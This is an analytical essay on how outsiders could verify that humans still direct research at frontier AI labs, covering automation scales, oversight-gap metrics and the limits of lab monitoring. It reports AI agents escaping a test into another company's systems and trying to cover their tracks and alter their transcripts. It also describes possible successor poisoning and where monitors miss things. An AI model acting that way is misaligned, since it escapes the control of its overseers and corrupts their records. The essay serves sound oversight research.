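# How outsiders can check whether humans still direct the research at a frontier AI lab

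## What outsiders want to confirm and why it is hard to see

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They now use their own models to help build the next ones. Using AI to carry out parts of AI research and development, from writing code to choosing experiments, is called research automation. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish figures on how much of the work their models do, and both say that people still decide its direction. In September 2026 OpenAI wrote that its people set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

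A regulator, rival company or member of the public who wants to know whether humans still direct a lab's research needs more than a human name on each decision. Research is human-directed when people set the aims, understand the work well enough to judge it, make the consequential decisions and can stop it. Someone who approves a change they had no time to read, or could not have followed, has given only nominal approval. In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan, Cundy and colleagues (2025) cite a red line that international scientists suggested in 2024, under which no AI system should improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. They concede that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear. An outsider therefore has to confirm, among other things, what people understood when they approved a decision, and a list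 of approvals is poor evidence of that.

### How a lab makes a frontier model, and where AI does the work

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides the research into four activities. Researchers come up with ideas, such as a training technique that might improve performance or an explanation for a model's odd behaviour, and rank them. They design experiments to test the ideas, which mostly means writing and debugging code and collecting data. They run the experiments, sometimes across many machines, and watch for failures. Then they analyse the results, which suggest new ideas, and the cycle starts again. From time to time, the lab's leaders use what the experiments have shown to decide whether to commit a large share of the company's computing power to training a new model.

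*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, sorts the same work by job. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and allocate computing power. Research engineers write the code, keep experiments from crashing, fix bugs and build the simulated environments in which models train. AI has taken on the engineers' tasks first. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. According to OpenAI, agents (models that work through a task on their own, running code and using tools) put in 3.1 workdays for every human workday in its research organisation as of mid-August 2026. Both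 figures measure labour, but they don't show who decided what it was for.

The argument about direction concerns the scientists' list, and AI has started on that too. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which a group of Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured how much of the gap was closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, over 800 cumulative hours and for about $18,000 of computing, and they designed every experiment themselves. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models. Anthropic wrote that "direction-setting was the only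 meaningful role a human played." One can read that as evidence that people still direct the research, or as evidence of how little directing it can involve.

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI models, has since looked more closely. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports on an 11-week investigation. According to a long extract in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, METR found that AI speeds up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger role. METR introduces this finding with the words "We were told". It had interviews, staff surveys and internal documents to compare with what it heard, but it was still at least partly passing on testimony about the point outsiders most want settled.

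### Why it matters who directs the work

One worry is that errors in a current model's work will carry over into the next model. Labs use current models to filter training data, grade answers and help with safety training. Toner and colleagues describe an employee of a frontier lab who had internal AI tools generate around a thousand training environments for future models, far more than he could have made himself. If those environments reward the wrong behaviour by mistake and nobody checks them closely, the next model learns it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) also describes how a misaligned model (one with goals that its makers did not intend) might deliberately try to poison its successor. Apollo, which tests models for this kind of behaviour, presents this as a possibility and doesn't claim that anyone has caught it happening.

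Reviewers have little time because agents produce more code, experiments and decisions per day than people can. Anthropic says human code review has already become a bottleneck inside the company. The pace of the whole field may also be rising. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had before October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Faster progress leaves everyone less time to notice a problem, including people in government who may not know that anything has changed. Participants in the Georgetown workshop disagreed about how likely a runaway acceleration is, but they broadly agreed that one could happen. Toner and colleagues warn that it could go on in secret inside the companies, with few visible effects until the resulting systems start to operate outside them.

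Outsiders also want to know how many people make the decisions. Chan and colleagues point out that if a lab needs far fewer researchers, decisions to develop and deploy dangerous capabilities could end up with a handful of people who face few internal or external checks. A smaller research staff also means fewer people inside the lab who can object to those decisions.

Chan and colleagues combine these concerns into one quantity, the oversight gap, which is the difference between the oversight a research process needs and the oversight it gets. Automation can widen or narrow this gap, and the case that it narrows it is worth taking seriously. Unlike human researchers, AI agents leave extensive logs of what they did and often of their reasoning. A lab can also monitor them continuously, which few employees would accept. Agents that take over routine coding give their human colleagues more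 time for checking, and better models may make fewer mistakes. Programming offers a precedent, since developers who moved from machine-level instructions to higher-level languages could no longer see the details but still got software that behaved roughly as they intended. There is also some direct evidence from Anthropic, which reviewed past failures of its public chatbot service and found that an automated Claude review of every code change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them before release.

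The incidents of 2026 are a reason not to rely on this too heavily. In July, OpenAI agents broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The outside researchers who investigated had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to other AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes one of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, describing the results as "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". Gioino's *'We can't trust them completely'* (2026) reports Sam Manning of the think tank GovAI as saying that the agents in the incident had tried to cover their tracks and modify their own reasoning transcripts. Logs are therefore reliable only as far as they are protected from tampering. Chan and colleagues themselves note that the hours automation frees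 may well go into building more capable models instead of checking the existing ones.

A further limit, and a more important one here, is that the logs sit on the lab's own servers. Automation could make a lab's managers better informed about their own research than they have ever been without giving outsiders any more information.

### Why the process stays out of sight

Labs use new models internally before they release them, sometimes long before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found three unreleased models behind much of the acceleration at Anthropic, all of which finished training between July and October 2026. Brinton's November 2026 forum post, *If it's not safe for the public*, uses METR's chart to estimate the gap between the best model that most Anthropic employees could use and the best one on public sale. He estimates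 that the gap averaged about 5 points from late February to late September, on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. The figure is one reader's estimate, but the direction of the gap is not in dispute. An outsider who tests the newest public model is therefore probably not testing the model that does the lab's research.

The conditions outsiders see may also differ from those inside a lab. Gioino reports that OpenAI said it had "intentionally not enabled" its safeguards in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and that Anthropic said the Claude models that broke into three companies during tests ran without the monitoring it applies to public versions. Labs have reasons to turn safeguards off in security tests, so these cases are weak evidence of how either company supervises ordinary research, but they do show that the safeguards on a public product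 are no guide to those used internally.

Trade secrecy also limits what outsiders can see. Toner and colleagues describe the information outsiders get as "patchy" and give several reasons. Labs have little incentive to spend money collecting it, the details of how they fit models into their research are part of their competitive advantage, and they may choose what to share with investors in mind. METR ran into the problem of competitive advantage when it submitted a report of about 100 pages to Anthropic, which had the right to redact it. METR says the company removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces the defence by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what drives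 the speedup would be commercially harmful and would give other developers a roadmap for going faster. The concern about speeding up other developers is a real safety argument, but it covers the same material that would let a reader judge who drives the research. Outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted text was removed for safety and how much for commercial reasons.

An outsider also cannot tell from the finished model who directed the research. If a person and an agent would have picked the same experiment, and the lab trains on the result either way, the model comes out the same, so no test of it could show which of them chose it. Apollo Research makes a related point about safety testing in general, that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. Evidence about who directed the work exists mainly in approval records, agent logs,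 computing schedules, messages between colleagues and the memories of staff. The lab holds nearly all of these records and employs nearly all of these staff.

### What a regulator, a rival and the public can each get

Of the three, only a regulator can compel an answer, and so far its powers are poorly suited to this question. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and California's SB 53 both require or encourage labs to disclose safety information, but as of January 2026 Toner and colleagues found that they did little to expose research automation, and that the EU's AI Act might not cover internal use outside the EU at all. Regulators have more power after something has gone wrong. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80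 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A lawsuit can uncover internal documents, but it deals with past events. Toner and colleagues also caution that legal requirements could make labs more guarded, for example by giving their lawyers more say over what they share, whereas some workshop participants with government experience spoke well of the labs' willingness to share information with officials informally.

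A rival lab can't demand information, but it understands the work better than any official because it does the same work and knows roughly what a given pace of releases would take. The secrecy is also meant to keep rivals out. Anthropic described its redactions to METR as protecting information that could accelerate other developers. Rivals still have a strong reason to want to know whether humans direct the research. Anthropic says it expects that it would slow down or pause if other labs near the frontier verifiably did the same. It says verification is hard because training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, the equipment has many other uses, and whoever secretly continues could take the lead.

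Members of the public, and the journalists and academics who inform them, can read what labs publish, try the models they sell and listen to staff who choose to speak. OpenAI has said that this is too little. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* quotes its view that the public needs to understand how the most capable systems "are driving research progress" inside frontier labs. For now, the public mostly learns about this from assessors whom the labs invite in. Depending on the task, OpenAI offers its assessors source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with the responsible engineers. But Mother Jones found that OpenAI in many cases approves the members of the assessors' teams and can choose which staff they speak to, and METR reported that Anthropic turned down a small number of its requests for data. The Indian Express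 quotes METR as saying of its redacted report that the public "has to rely on METR's judgment much more than would be ideal".

### Two ways to get the answer wrong

This kind of evidence can lead an outsider to clear a lab where human control has lapsed, or to accuse one where it has not. For example, the fact that Claude wrote 80% of the code doesn't prove that people have lost control, because engineers may have set every task and read every important change. Human sign-off on each change doesn't settle the question either, since the people signing off may not have had time to read the code. Even deep access can leave doubt. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but still considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning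 threshold.

The damage from false accusations is easy to underestimate. The labs that publish most about their automation are the easiest to accuse, so a regulator who accuses a lab whenever a number is high will teach the others to publish less. A rival that wrongly decides a competitor has handed its research over to machines may feel that it has to do the same. But an accused lab will protest and can open its records, so a false accusation has some chance of being corrected. A wrongly cleared lab has no reason to reopen the matter, and its managers may not know that anything is wrong. Anthropic published one employee's remark about the days when everything breaks: "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." That is one person on a bad day, but if many people at a lab could say the same, the lab might still sincerely report that humans direct its research.

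## Which facts would show that humans are in charge

The four parts of human-directed research are separate claims, and each can be false while the other three are true.

- People set the research aims. Records that staff chose the questions before agents began work on them would support this. If agents draw up the list of ideas and staff mostly work down it, the claim is in trouble.
- People make the consequential decisions, such as whether to start a large training run, how to divide computing power between teams and when to deploy a model. One large run that nobody decided to start would count heavily against this.
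- People understand what they approve. They should be able to explain what a piece of work does, why they believe the result and what could go wrong, without asking the model.
- People can stop the work, and sometimes do. The power alone is weak evidence. If staff never reject anything in a year, the agents may be excellent or the staff may not be looking.

Chan and colleagues similarly define oversight of AI research as the extent to which people understand the process and exercise informed control over it. Setting aims, making decisions and stopping work are all forms of control, but the control is informed only if staff understand the work. If they don't, claims that they do these three things are weaker evidence that humans are in charge.

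Humans can be in charge without working on every task. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, commenting on Anthropic's automation figures, argues that delegating a task to AI is different from automating the process it belongs to. He expects AI to take over anything that people can specify as a task, while people keep the essential but hard-to-formalise work in between. He thinks humans can stay in control as long as they check the overall process at enough points and labs invest in human understanding. This is partly a prediction, and he accepts that a fully closed loop could change this balance. Still, his argument suggests that outsiders should look at the whole path from idea to trained model and ask where people intervene.

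*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from frontier labs, universities and elsewhere. Fifteen of them distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected AI to have more trouble coming up with ideas. Two thought that AI could produce plenty of ideas and that the hard part was telling good ones from bad. If those two are right, who proposed an experiment matters less than who rejected the alternatives, and why.

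### How much of each task AI does

To find out who makes which decisions at a lab, an outsider needs a list of the work done there. Economists who study automation often use O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 American jobs by their tasks, but its entries are too broad to help here. For example, one task listed for computer research scientists is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software".

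Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) offers a more detailed list. Epoch, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compiled over sixty tasks from existing literature and brainstorming, and sorted them into six categories that follow the research cycle. The "Run" category, for example, covers watching training runs for problems, maintaining large computing clusters and keeping models available to users. Epoch split a task wherever AI might plausibly take over its parts at very different times, and was especially careful with tasks that need judgement, such as deciding whether to scale up a training recipe.

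Epoch then rated how far current AI automates each task, on a scale from 0 to 5. Anthropic now rates its own research on this scale, and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the levels as AL0 to AL5.

| Level | What AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| AL0, not used | Nothing | All of the work |
| AL1, marginal | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing | Works much as before |
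| AL2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Mostly drives, and reviews everything |
| AL3, collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction | Makes the calls and joins the pieces together |
| AL4, leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request | Supervises, corrects course and approves the output |
| AL5, autonomous | Does the task from end to end | Little or nothing |

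Epoch describes its ratings as quite subjective and warns that future AI systems may make progress in ways that a list based on human work would miss entirely.

AL4, in which an agent does most of the work and a human supervises and approves it, is the hardest for an outsider to assess because it covers both human-directed research and nominal approval. Suppose a researcher asks an agent to compare three training recipes and recommend one for scaling up. The agent runs the experiments, analyses the results and writes a two-page memo. In human-directed research, she might decide beforehand what result would convince her, notice that the winning recipe's test questions closely resemble its training data, and send the agent back to try again. Her approval would be nominal if the memo were the thirtieth she had received that day and she approved it after the first paragraph.

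*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) makes the same criticism, that the definition of "leads" does not require understanding. It quotes Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code anymore. His remark suggests that the hurried version of the story is realistic. It doesn't prove that his own approvals are nominal, since a good researcher can often judge an experiment from its design and results.

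The scale also leaves out who chose the task. Agents that restart crashed training runs with no human involved have reached AL5 on that task, but the lab has given up very little direction of its research by letting them do it. A lab that reaches AL4 on choosing which model to train next may have given up a great deal, even if its average across all tasks is lower. I would therefore put little weight on an average rating.

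The ratings for the few tasks that involve choosing aims or committing resources matter much more, but even those are not enough without evidence of how people supervised the work.

### The oversight gap and how to measure it

Chan and colleagues describe an oversight gap between how much oversight research demands and how much it gets. They distinguish both from oversight capacity, which is how much oversight the lab could provide given its monitoring tools and its staff's expertise and time.

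For example, suppose agents produce 1,000 changes a week that need careful human review. Staff have the time and knowledge to review 600 but review only 200, leaving a gap of 800 unreviewed changes. If the lab hires enough people to review all 1,000 but assigns them to new experiments, capacity rises and the gap stays at 800. If the agents' output doubles, the gap grows to 1,800 even though nobody has become less careful.

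Actual oversight has no such convenient unit. Chan and colleagues also don't say how much oversight is enough, because people disagree about how much research speed to give up for it. They look instead at changes in the demand for oversight, and propose 14 metrics for tracking automation, AI progress and oversight. In the table, feasibility is how easily a lab could collect the data, and sensitivity is how much the lab could lose by sharing them.

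| Metric | What it shows | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI performance on research tests | Whether AI could do parts of the research | High | Low |
| 2. AI compared with people and mixed teams | Whether people still improve the results | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| 3. Oversight red-teaming | How often the lab's safeguards catch an AI told to sabotage research | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
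| 4. Misalignment tests | How prone models are to behaviour that needs more oversight | High | Low to moderate |
| 5. Compute efficiency | How quickly the computing needed for a given performance falls | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| 6. Staff surveys | How much staff think AI helps, and with what | High | Low |
| 7. AI use in high-stakes decisions | How AI shapes major choices, and who checks it | Low to moderate | High |
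| 8. Researchers' time | How much time goes on research, directing AI and reviewing its output | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| 9. Oversight retrospectives | How many defects AI work contains, and when people find them | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| 10. Subversion incidents | How often AI tries to undermine real research work | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| 11. Headcount and performance | Whether fewer people do the research, and how unequal their output is | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
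| 12. Distribution of computing power | Whether more of it goes to running the lab's own models internally | Moderate to high | High |
| 13. Capital share | How much of research spending goes on computing | High | Moderate |
| 14. AI permission lists | What AI may do, and with what human approval | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

Research tests and staff surveys are the two metrics that labs have the least reason to keep private, but they reveal little about who directs the work. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* recommended that Anthropic change the framing of its staff surveys, ask more people and offer more detailed response options. Data on major decisions, defects and permissions would be far more useful, but labs have more reason to keep them private. METR ran into this problem when Anthropic redacted most of its best evidence.

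Chan and colleagues suggest giving the most sensitive figures only to auditors or key officials, or combining them into industry-wide totals. Totals would protect each lab's secrets but couldn't show whether people direct the research at any particular lab. The labs would collect most of the data themselves, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a lab might understate its automation for fear of government intervention. They propose that independent third parties corroborate the figures or collect some of them.

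None of the 14 metrics directly tests whether staff understand what they approve. Testing that would probably take something closer to an oral examination. The metrics also don't count how often people say no, though one of the proposed survey questions comes close.

### Decisions, time, defects and permissions

In the survey on high-stakes decisions, staff would report for each decision whether AI proposed the initial options, supplied analysis, drafted the memo, or raised a risk that changed the outcome. They would also report whether people adopted any of its recommendations without significant changes, how crucial its involvement was, and how they oversaw it.

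The answer about initial options is evidence about who sets the aims. If an agent offers five experiments and a manager picks one, the agent has still ruled out everything that isn't on the list. The answer about unmodified recommendations gives a rough estimate of how often people accept AI's recommendations unchanged. Chan and colleagues suggest adding the survey to existing approval procedures, such as the sign-off for a training run, which would reach people while they still remember what happened. They also note that researchers may play down AI's role to protect their reputations. The lab also has to define which decisions count as high-stakes, and it could easily leave out a hundred medium-sized experiments that together determine the direction of the research.

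To measure researchers' time, a lab would install software that sorts what people do on their screens into categories, such as writing code, designing experiments, directing agents and reviewing AI output. Chan and colleagues want labs to report the mean and median share of time spent on each. A high mean for reviewing with a median near zero would suggest that a small group does almost all of it. An outsider who also knows how many changes the agents produce can work out the average review time per change. If that average is only a few seconds, the lab will struggle to argue that people read every change.

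Longer review times are harder to interpret. The software can't measure concentration, and it doesn't record the thinking a researcher does away from work, such as working out on the way home what is wrong with an experiment. Time use may also shift because the company has changed its priorities. The trend still matters, since labs have a strong incentive to cut review. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic sees its review backlog as an example of Amdahl's law, in which speeding up one part of a process exposes the next slowest part. A professor whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected companies to try "by all means" to remove humans who become bottlenecks.

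Defects give some idea of whether review works. A lab would randomly sample code changes, data analyses and training-run monitoring logs. For each, it would record whether a person reviewed the work, how much AI helped with the review, what defects turned up, when, and how serious they were. A defect that surfaces after the work is in use has escaped review. Chan and colleagues regard this as the only metric that directly tracks the oversight gap.

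The most useful comparison may be between work that people reviewed and work that they didn't. If serious defects get through equally often in both, the reviews probably achieve little. But labs tend to send their riskiest work to human reviewers, which could make good reviewers look ineffective. Assigning some similar changes to review at random would help correct for this. A low number of defects can also mislead, because a lab that doesn't look for mistakes will find few. And labs may define review differently, with one counting a quick glance and another only a detailed check.

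Permission lists are simpler. They set out which actions AI may take, such as changing production code, starting training runs, deploying models or opening sensitive data, and what human approval each one needs. Labs that use agents must already make these choices, so Chan and colleagues think writing them down is fairly feasible. A list that lets agents start large training runs without approval undermines a lab's claim that humans are in charge, because it shows that people don't make all the consequential decisions. A strict list is much weaker evidence that humans are in charge, because managers may grant exceptions freely or approve requests without reading them. Chan and colleagues would have labs record notable departures from the default, and an outsider should probably read those records before the list itself.

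### Two labs with the same share of AI-written code

Two invented labs, Alder and Birch, show how the metrics work together. Each has 500 researchers and merges 10,000 code changes a week. AI writes 90% of the code at both, and both require human approval before an agent starts a large training run. The figures for decisions, defects and exemptions cover three months.

| Measure | Alder | Birch |
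|---|---|---|
| Share of code written by AI | 90% | 90% |
| Code changes with a human sign-off | 100% | 100% |
| Major decisions with an AI recommendation | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Recommendations adopted without significant change | 11 | 19 |
| Recommendations rejected | 3 | 0 |
| Average review time per researcher per week | 12 hours | 1 hour |
| Average review time per code change | 36 minutes | 3 minutes |
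| Serious defects caught in review, out of 40 found in all | 30 | 4 |
| Large runs started under an exemption | 1 | 14 |

A journalist who saw only the first three rows would think the labs were identical. The 90% figure is a weak guide even to how much faster the engineers work. According to a guess in a blog post from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, such a share would less than double their productivity, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of very little value.

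Alder does better on the remaining rows, although Birch could have good explanations for several of them. Its agents might give better advice, which would justify accepting nearly all of it, and its code changes might be smaller and quicker to check. But reviewers at both labs had 40 known serious defects to find, and Birch's missed 36, which makes these explanations less convincing. The exemptions are also worrying, because if Birch had attached its decision survey to the sign-off for training runs, the survey would have missed the 14 exempted runs.

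Suppose instead that Birch's agents had produced only two serious defects in the same period. Staff might then be right to accept 19 recommendations out of 20, and an outsider couldn't tell whether they would have noticed a bad one. One way to find out would be to add a few deliberately flawed recommendations to the approval process and count how many the staff approve. Chan and colleagues propose similar red-teaming, but Bodkin and colleagues interpret it as mainly a test of automated safeguards, with little bearing on what the people involved understand.

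The table doesn't fully establish that humans are in charge at Alder either. Alder's staff clearly make decisions and sometimes refuse, but the table doesn't record who proposed the options, so it leaves open who sets the aims. It also suggests, but doesn't establish, that the staff understand the work. Bodkin and colleagues observe that how often people intervene in agents' work doesn't show whether they understand the code or just keep sending it back until the output looks right. Alder's figure of 36 minutes per change has the same limitation.

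### Nobody has said how much is too much

Alder and Birch are easy to judge because they differ so much, but a real lab might spend 12 minutes on each change and accept 15 of 20 recommendations. Chan and colleagues don't say at what value any of their metrics becomes alarming. This is Bodkin and colleagues' main objection to relying on such metrics. They add that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed thresholds at which its own published figures would trigger limits.

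Many researchers doubt that anyone could set a good threshold. The people whom Field and colleagues interviewed disagreed about "red lines", limits that should trigger a major response from developers or governments. A forecaster at a nonprofit said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk of runaway AI progress. For example, a limit on the share of AI-written code would be easy to measure, but Alder and Birch would both break it or both comply.

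Others raised practical objections. One lab researcher said that getting people to verify compliance would be a nightmare. Another participant worried that a limit could be set too early and block useful work, or too late to be useful. But simple rules had some support. A former lab researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", and that trustworthiness is an advantage when the alternative is to rely on a lab's own judgement. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part in the interviews, held in August and September 2025, so the interviews are better evidence of what the objections are than of how many researchers share them.

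The labs' safety policies do set thresholds for research automation, but these concern how capable the models are or how fast research moves. Anthropic's policy, as quoted by Chan and colleagues, refers to compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". A lab could cross that threshold while people still direct its research, or lose control of the research well before then. It can also be hard to tell when a lab has crossed such a threshold. METR estimates Anthropic's speedup at 1.3 to 3 times, a range too wide to show whether it has passed a twofold threshold, even if the baselines matched. thezvi quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who personally thinks Anthropic has already passed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its policy.

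A deeper problem with a threshold based on the share of automated work is that this share may not reflect how much control humans have. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could do nearly all of the research while progress still depended on one human activity, such as setting the overall direction. Automating that last activity could speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the metrics. A rise from 40% to 90% might therefore matter less for human control than a rise from 98% to 100%. Most of the metrics would also show the change only after it had happened.

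This is a reason to look for particular failures instead of a critical percentage. A large training run that nobody approved, a major decision that nobody at the lab can explain, or a stop order that the agents didn't obey would each count against a lab, whatever its other figures were. Narayanan similarly argues that regulators would do better to target a fully closed research loop than to limit computing power. Rules of this kind still need definitions of a large run and a real approval, so the forecaster's objection applies to them too. But they bear more directly on what outsiders want to know than a limit on AI-written code would.

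Trends within a single lab can also help. Chan and colleagues say that a simultaneous rise in AI's role in major decisions and in defects in its work could be a serious concern. Outsiders can notice such a rise without agreeing on a safe level of either, but they need the same figures, defined the same way, every month. Five of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed clearly preferred transparency to fixed limits, and one of them wanted mandatory reporting and monitoring so that people could make informed decisions as the technology develops.

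## What labs publish about their own automation

Anthropic has gone some way towards publishing regular figures with fixed definitions. Its post of 17 September 2026, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, gives the company's own numbers for how much of its research Claude does, how it monitors its agents and how it divides its computing power. In one July week, safety work got about 6% of the computing power used for research, and 12% of the computing power used for AI-driven research. The post is a useful example to learn from because enough is known about its methods for a reader to analyse the numbers closely.

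### How Anthropic built its automation index

Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from records of its own work from July 2026. The records included Slack messages and other internal documents, according to Mint. Anthropic sorted the work into categories, with 378 at the most detailed level. Globaia, a site that charts AI progress, gives designing experiments and fixing a broken training run as examples.

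Claude did the rating. One copy, the investigator, examined how much of the work AI had done. A separate copy, the judge, chose an automation level from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (no human). The copy that gathers the evidence therefore doesn't also choose the level. But the split doesn't help with mistakes that both copies would make, such as taking a confident Slack message as proof that an agent finished the job.

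Anthropic then compared Claude's ratings with its employees' ratings. Globaia reports that they matched exactly 59% of the time and were within one level of each other 97% of the time. Two employees rating the same task matched exactly only 35% of the time. Employees can agree with Claude more than with each other if their ratings scatter widely and Claude tends to pick a level near the middle. So the comparison is decent evidence that Claude is a steadier rater than any one employee, but it can't reveal a bias that Claude and the staff share. If employees like to think they direct their agents closely, they will rate the work AL3, and Claude, reading their messages about it, may well do the same.

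Work records also miss some decisions made in conversation. Two researchers who plan the next month's experiments over lunch may leave no record of it, while their agents' attempts to carry out the plan fill several Slack channels. And if Anthropic keeps rating the 378 categories from July, months will be easy to compare, but its index won't count new kinds of agent work until Anthropic updates the list.

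### What the 26% covers

In August 2026, 26% of Anthropic's research and development was at AL4, where Claude leads and a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above and that no measured area had reached AL5. Globaia puts the AL4 share at 1% in March, then 3%, 12%, 14%, 22% and 26% over the next five months.

The 26% depends heavily on how Claude separates AL3 from AL4. Based on the published figures, Claude would rate 260 of every 1,000 tasks AL4 and at least about 640 AL3. If it rated one in five of those 640 tasks too low, the true AL4 share would be about 39%. If it instead rated one in five of the AL4 tasks too high, the true share would be about 21%. Errors of this size are plausible, since Claude and the staff gave different ratings 41% of the time. The 97% figure doesn't rule out such errors, because AL3 and AL4 are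 only one level apart. Anthropic's chart shows margins of error, but Globaia notes that Anthropic doesn't publish them as numbers.

The absence of any AL5 work is only limited evidence that humans still direct the research. Mint describes AL5 as an AI system identifying a problem, deciding what to do about it, developing and testing a solution, and deploying it, all without a human. A task would probably stay at AL4 if a human only clicked to approve it at the end. A lab could therefore truthfully report no AL5 work even if all its human approvals were a formality.

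The work below AL3, less than a tenth of the total, is the most relevant to who directs the research. Epoch's own ratings of typical practice at frontier labs, which it admits are subjective, suggest why. As Globaia summarises them, AI already leads in writing code, generating training data, launching runs and reviewing code, but plays only a marginal part (AL1) in choosing what to work on, allocating computing power and deciding what to release. If Anthropic's research follows the same pattern, most of the human direction is in the work below AL3, and Claude could take over much of it while the share at AL3 or above rose only from 92% to 98%.

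The rating for code review should worry anyone who relies on review as the human check. If AI writes the code and also leads the review, a person may approve the code based on one model's review of another model's code.

### Who checks thirty thousand agents

Anthropic's monitoring figures concern a different part of the claim, whether people can stop the work. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out, to prevent fast, irreversible harm such as an agent copying a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). A second monitor checks the agents' transcripts afterwards for problems that develop more slowly, such as signs of misalignment.

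Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August and found that its online monitor blocked about one in 47,000. That is about 21,000 blocked actions in the month, or nearly 5,000 a week. Globaia reports that people review each one within a week. At five minutes per action, the reviews would take about ten people working full time. It would be useful to know how many people Anthropic has assigned to them.

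The second monitor flags about 100,000 transcripts a week. Further automated checks sort these, and people see about 50 of the most serious cases, or one in 2,000 flagged transcripts. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the monitor flags one or two transcripts per thousand, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million a week. People therefore see roughly one in every one to two million transcripts.

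Reading fifty a week could still be enough if the software is good at picking out the worst cases. Anthropic could test this by having people read a random sample of the flagged transcripts that never reached a human. If they found even one serious case per thousand, the system would be missing about 100 a week, twice the number of transcripts people now read. A low block rate is also ambiguous, since well-behaved agents and a poor monitor would both produce one. The missing number is how many harmful actions the monitor lets through, which is usually estimated by planting some and counting how many it misses.

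The published figures don't quite fit together either. With 50 to 100 million transcripts a week and not much more than a billion decisions a month, each transcript would contain only two to five decisions, which is very few for agents that can work for hours. Perhaps a transcript covers only a fragment of an agent's work, or the two monitors cover different sets of agents. The explanation may be mundane, but readers need it before they can combine the two sets of figures. Anthropic's claim that it monitors 100% of actions also applies only to the one platform.

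Neither monitor checks for a loss of human direction. An agent that proposes a sensible experiment, runs it and recommends the next one does nothing to set off an alarm. If Claude chose all of Anthropic's experiments in December and the staff went along with every one, the number of blocked actions might not change.

### Why the labs' numbers don't compare

OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday means that agents put in about 76% of all workdays in its research organisation. That is about three times Anthropic's 26%, but the two figures count different work, so the labs could be running their research in exactly the same way. An agent that works under close direction all day adds a full day to OpenAI's count but nothing to Anthropic's 26%, because such work is AL3.

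Workdays are also a strange unit for software. If Anthropic's 30,000 agents ran around the clock, they would work 90,000 eight-hour days every 24 hours. Even with 5,000 researchers, an invented figure, that would be 18 agent workdays per person per day. This is six times OpenAI's ratio, but it wouldn't show that Anthropic is six times as automated. To interpret OpenAI's ratio, an outsider would need to know how OpenAI converts agent activity into workdays and whether it counts attempts that staff discarded.

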